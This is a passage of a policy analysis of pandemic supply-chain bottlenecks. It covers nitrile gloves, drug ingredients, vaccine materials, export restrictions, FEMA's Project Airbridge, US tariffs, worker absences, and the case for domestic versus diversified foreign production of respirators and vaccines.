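The shortage of nitrile gloves, which are made of synthetic rubber, took longer to end. Malaysia made roughly two thirds of the world's medical gloves. At Top Glove, the largest manufacturer, the wait for nitrile gloves rose from about 40 days to more than a year. In November 2020 the Malaysian government ordered the company to close 28 factories in stages because thousands of its workers, many of them living in crowded dormitories, had caught COVID-19. Malaysian and Chinese companies eventually added so much capacity that the shortage turned into a glut.

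Shortages of drug ingredients can spread from one country to another. *To fight tomorrow's pandemic, we need to think like the military today* (Osterholm and Olshaker, 2020) reports that factories abroad, mostly in China and India, made more than 85% of the drugs that American patients needed each day to stay alive. By April 2020, the sedatives used to put patients on ventilators were running short. India buys about two thirds of its drug ingredients from China. When Chinese factories closed in early 2020, India restricted exports of 26 ingredients and medicines, including paracetamol. It lifted most of these restrictions about five weeks later, as Chinese production recovered.

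| Input | Main suppliers | Longest typical wait | What ended the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioreactor bags | A few companies, mostly American and German | 10 to 12 months | Expansion, new suppliers, falling demand |
| Sterile filters | Largely the same companies | 9 to 12 months | The same |
| Glass vials | Several large makers in Europe, the US and Japan | Longer than usual, but no general shortage | Early expansion of a large market |
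| Lipids for mRNA | A few plants, mainly in Europe and North America | Months | New production lines at chemical companies |
| Nitrile gloves | Malaysia, then Thailand and China | More than a year | New factories, then a glut |
| Drug ingredients | China and India | Varied by drug | Chinese factories reopened and India eased its restrictions |

Of these shortages, only India's export restrictions ended within the 79 days that RAND's fast scenario allows.

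### Checking a manufacturer's estimates

Emergent BioSolutions' *Bridging the Gap* (2026) gives longer lead times than most of these. According to the company, vials, stoppers, filters and similar parts "routinely" take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and hiring enough people to triple a workforce takes 8 to 12 months. Both are internal estimates from a company that sells medical countermeasures to governments and benefits if they buy more in advance.

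The figure for parts is plausible for a crisis but looks too high for ordinary times. In April 2021, near the peak of demand, BioPharm International reported forecasts of 12- or 15-month delays for some materials, but sterile filters had taken two or three months before the pandemic. A vaccine plant told GAO in 2020 that it was waiting four to 12 weeks for items that had normally shipped within one. Emergent's own products may depend on unusual parts with a single approved supplier, which would explain some of the difference. A planner should allow 12 months or more for parts ordered after an attack, when everyone else is ordering them too, but should not assume that building a reserve beforehand takes as long.

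No independent source confirms the time needed to triple a workforce, though other evidence also suggests that skilled workers are hard to find quickly. A COVID-19 vaccine plant told GAO that it had trouble filling middle and senior management jobs, which include responsibility for quality. The Defense Department lent 16 people to two plants for quality control in late 2020, and they were still there in January 2021. The State Department also had to speed up visas for foreign technicians who installed and tested equipment.

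At the steady hiring pace implied by Emergent's figures, a plant with 100 workers would have about 143 to 165 by day 79, and many of the new workers would still be in training. Mask factories can grow much faster because most of their jobs take less training. The estimate is therefore a reason to prepare vaccine staff in advance, but it has little bearing on respirator production.

### Export restrictions

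By late April 2020, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports because of the pandemic. Most of the restrictions covered medical goods such as masks, gloves and medicines. Each restriction could keep supplies at home, but together they left importing countries with fewer sellers and higher prices. They also invited retaliation, which could hurt a country that blocked mask exports but needed another country's filters.

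The European Union and India both restricted vaccine exports in 2021 after cases rose at home, which slowed deliveries elsewhere, according to the National Academies. India's decision did the most harm to poorer countries because COVAX, the international program that supplied them, was relying on the Serum Institute of India for doses.

Sources disagree about whether the United States banned exports of vaccine ingredients. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute accused it of embargoing them, and France's president made a similar charge. The National Academies also describe the US measures as export restrictions. Bown calls the accusation factually incorrect, since American suppliers could still export and did. But they had to fill priority orders for US vaccine makers first. Bown and Bollyky (2021) argue that these orders were a response to a global shortage, not its cause, but that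 their secrecy let critics assume the worst.

Bown is right that the United States did not legally ban exports, but managers of a foreign plant waiting for bags would have noticed little difference between a ban and being last in line. They could not see how long the line was, and US officials knew little about what plants in Europe and India needed. The government began to coordinate supplies with Europe in March 2021 and with India in April, and in June it removed the priority from three vaccines that Americans were not yet using. Bown (2023) lists rationing of inputs and poor information about cross-border supply chains among the problems that the American approach exposed.

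Better information about the supply of materials would have helped manufacturers. *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Supply Chain Landscape* (Downham, 2021) describes an online marketplace planned by CEPI, the vaccine funder, where manufacturers could anonymously offer spare materials and request what they lacked. It was due to open in June or July 2021, about a year and a half after the virus's genome was released. Such a marketplace is cheap enough to keep running between emergencies.

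### Flying in protective equipment

Even goods that other countries were willing to sell took weeks to cross the ocean. In March 2020 the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) began Project Airbridge, which paid to fly in protective equipment that private distributors such as McKesson and Cardinal Health had bought abroad. Part of each cargo went to areas with severe outbreaks and the rest to the distributors' regular customers, as FreightWaves' *FEMA winds down Project Airbridge* describes.

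By the end of June, 437 flights had carried about 1.2 billion items, according to CIDRAP's *US program sped delivery of 1.2 billion personal protective equipment items*. Flying cut the journey from about 40 days to seven. In RAND's fast scenario, infections would grow almost 800-fold in the 33 days saved.

But the cargo matters as much as the speed. About 945 million of the items flown in were gloves, and only 5 million were N95s, fewer than one for every three of RAND's 16 million vital workers. FEMA's inspector general later found that the flights had added to inventories that were already large, according to HSToday. FEMA had paid to fly in goods without knowing what distributors had in their warehouses.

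A better plan would reserve aircraft for the scarcest products. If a packed elastomeric respirator takes up two liters, 16 million of them would fill about 46 large cargo planes holding 700 cubic meters each, or about a tenth of the flights that Project Airbridge used. Air transport would not limit the supply of reusable respirators, but foreign factories would need to have them and their governments would need to allow their export.

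Governments can also pressure multinational companies. In April 2020 the Trump administration used the Defense Production Act to make 3M send 167 million N95s from its Chinese plants to the United States, according to Bown. This was 33 times as many as Project Airbridge carried, but China could have stopped the shipments.

### Dependence on China and India in 2026

The United States now uses tariffs to discourage imports of some of these goods. Under a schedule set in September 2024, tariffs on Chinese medical gloves were due to reach 100% at the start of 2026, and those on disposable masks and respirators 50%. A tariff on one country does not necessarily bring production home, because buyers can turn to another. For gloves, the obvious alternatives are Malaysia and Thailand, which are also overseas. Tariffs have not ended purchases from China either. New York was still handing out Chinese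 masks in July 2026.

The 100% drug tariff that Trump announced in September 2025 was for branded and patented drugs, but American dependence on India and China is greatest for generics, including most antibiotics and sedatives. Generics sell for so little that a tariff on them might lead some manufacturers to leave the US market instead of building a factory there. In August 2025 Trump had also ordered officials to fill a federal reserve with about six months' supply of the ingredients for some 26 critical drugs. A reserve protects patients sooner than a new factory would, if the country has plants that can turn the ingredients into medicines.

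### Workers who fall ill or stay home

COVID-19 killed a small share of the people it infected, and most absent workers returned. Even so, a third of US water utilities had staff shortages, and processed meat output fell by 40% at one point, according to Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues in *Developing back-up plans to protect vital sectors in catastrophic pandemics*.

Absences do the most damage where work needs several specialists at once. Suppose a control room has six qualified operators and needs at least four. If each is absent 10% of the time, independently of the others, the room has enough staff 98% of the time. At 40% absence, this drops to 54%. For a product that depends on five such teams, the chance that all five can work falls from 92% to 5%. In reality, colleagues infect one another, so their absences are not independent. Mulhall and colleagues note that a single infection can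 send a whole shift into quarantine, so an electricity company could run out of control room operators within weeks.

Workers would also be falling ill just as factories reached their highest output. In the earlier example of 16 million respirators, output rises steadily from day 30 to the deadline on day 79, so the factories make 49% of the respirators in the final two weeks. During those two weeks, infections among vital workers rise from about 3% to 50%. If a disease stopped half of the production planned for that period, the country would be about 4 million respirators short. Fear of infection could reduce output sooner.

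A power failure would affect every factory in the area at once. In February 2021, a winter storm cut electricity across much of Texas and shut many of the plants that make polypropylene, the plastic in N95 filters. Some took weeks to return to normal. An epidemic could cause similar failures by keeping power plant operators, repair crews and truck drivers away from work. Backup generators help only while they have fuel, and sites without a priority delivery contract might not get more.

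An attacker could cause such failures deliberately. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine, disrupted production at the drug company Merck, which had to borrow doses of its human papillomavirus vaccine from the US government's stockpile. The damage to Merck was probably accidental, but someone trying to stop vaccine production could halt several manufacturers by disabling one supplier of bags or lipids. Secrecy about suppliers gives some protection, but it also keeps governments from finding these weak points. Officials need a confidential list of the weak points and spare stock from a second supplier.

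### Protecting the factories first

The first respirators should go to the people who make more of them. This group has an estimated 270,000 people, made up of about 17,000 makers of protective equipment and some of the postal, telecommunications and energy workers they depend on. If they kept factories running at 0.8 million respirators a day, the peak rate RAND says is required, they would need about eight hours to replace the ones they had received.

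The group may be larger than this. Mulhall and colleagues give a 90% range of 100,000 to 660,000 respirators, based on the number of people who make protective equipment now. Raising output of elastomerics 40- to 100-fold would require more workers, as well as people to make the molds, silicone and plastic. Workers at foreign factories that supply American ones need protection too, and a US stockpile plan is unlikely to include them. A few thousand respirators could do more good at a foreign supplier than at home.

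Converted factories need extra precautions against infection. In 2020, textile mills recorded 36.6 viral infections per 10,000 full-time workers, compared with 7.9 in the industry that includes protective equipment. A mill that switches to masks may therefore need more space between machines, better air cleaning and shifts that never meet. Companies could house essential staff on site, as some utilities already can, but one infected person could then expose the whole team. Splitting staff into small groups that live and work separately would limit that risk.

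### Domestic production or several foreign suppliers

Many people cite the experience of 2020 as proof that a country should make its own protective goods. The National Defense University found that reliance on foreign supplies had slowed the American response. Domestic factories can deliver without a sea voyage or another government's permission, and their own government can inspect and protect them.

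Vaccines are the best counterexample to a policy of making everything at home. *How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic* (Bown and Bollyky, 2021) traced six vaccines to nearly 100 plants in many countries. Companies often built separate supply chains in several regions, partly because they feared export limits, according to CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine supply chains evolved over time*. By the end of 2021, Pfizer and BioNTech's European plants had supplied nearly three times as many doses as their American ones. If everything had been made at home, the world would have lost much of that output. Even a domestic plant can depend on foreign suppliers, since a vaccine factory may need 9,000 materials from 300 suppliers in about 30 countries, according to the National Academies.

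Having several suppliers works well if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three foreign suppliers independently has a 20% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is 0.8%. If there is also a 30% chance that a severe epidemic leads all three governments to ban exports at once, the chance of getting nothing rises to about 31%. A single domestic factory with a 20% chance of failing would then be safer than all three foreign suppliers. Using both the domestic factory and the foreign suppliers lowers the risk to about 6%. The true figure would be higher, because the epidemic that prompts the bans could also keep the domestic workers at home.

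An attack on many countries would be more likely than a factory fire or local outbreak to make governments ban exports at the same time. This favors domestic production of the goods that vital workers need within the first 80 days, above all respirators. Respirators have few ingredients, and a country the size of the United States could make nearly all of them. Keeping foreign suppliers under contract would still be wise, since a storm or cyberattack could stop the domestic plants.

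Full self-sufficiency in vaccines would be very expensive and would help only if the country had also chosen the right technology. Plants in several regions, standardized bags and agreements to share scarce materials would achieve more. Bollyky and Bown proposed an international agreement under which countries would subsidize suppliers together, but it never caught on. A government can stockpile some inputs without such an agreement. Making two doses of a vaccine like Pfizer's for each of 16 million vital workers would take less than 14 kilograms of the specialized lipid, which would fit in a freezer. The government would have to replace the lipid as it aged, and a different vaccine might need a different lipid.
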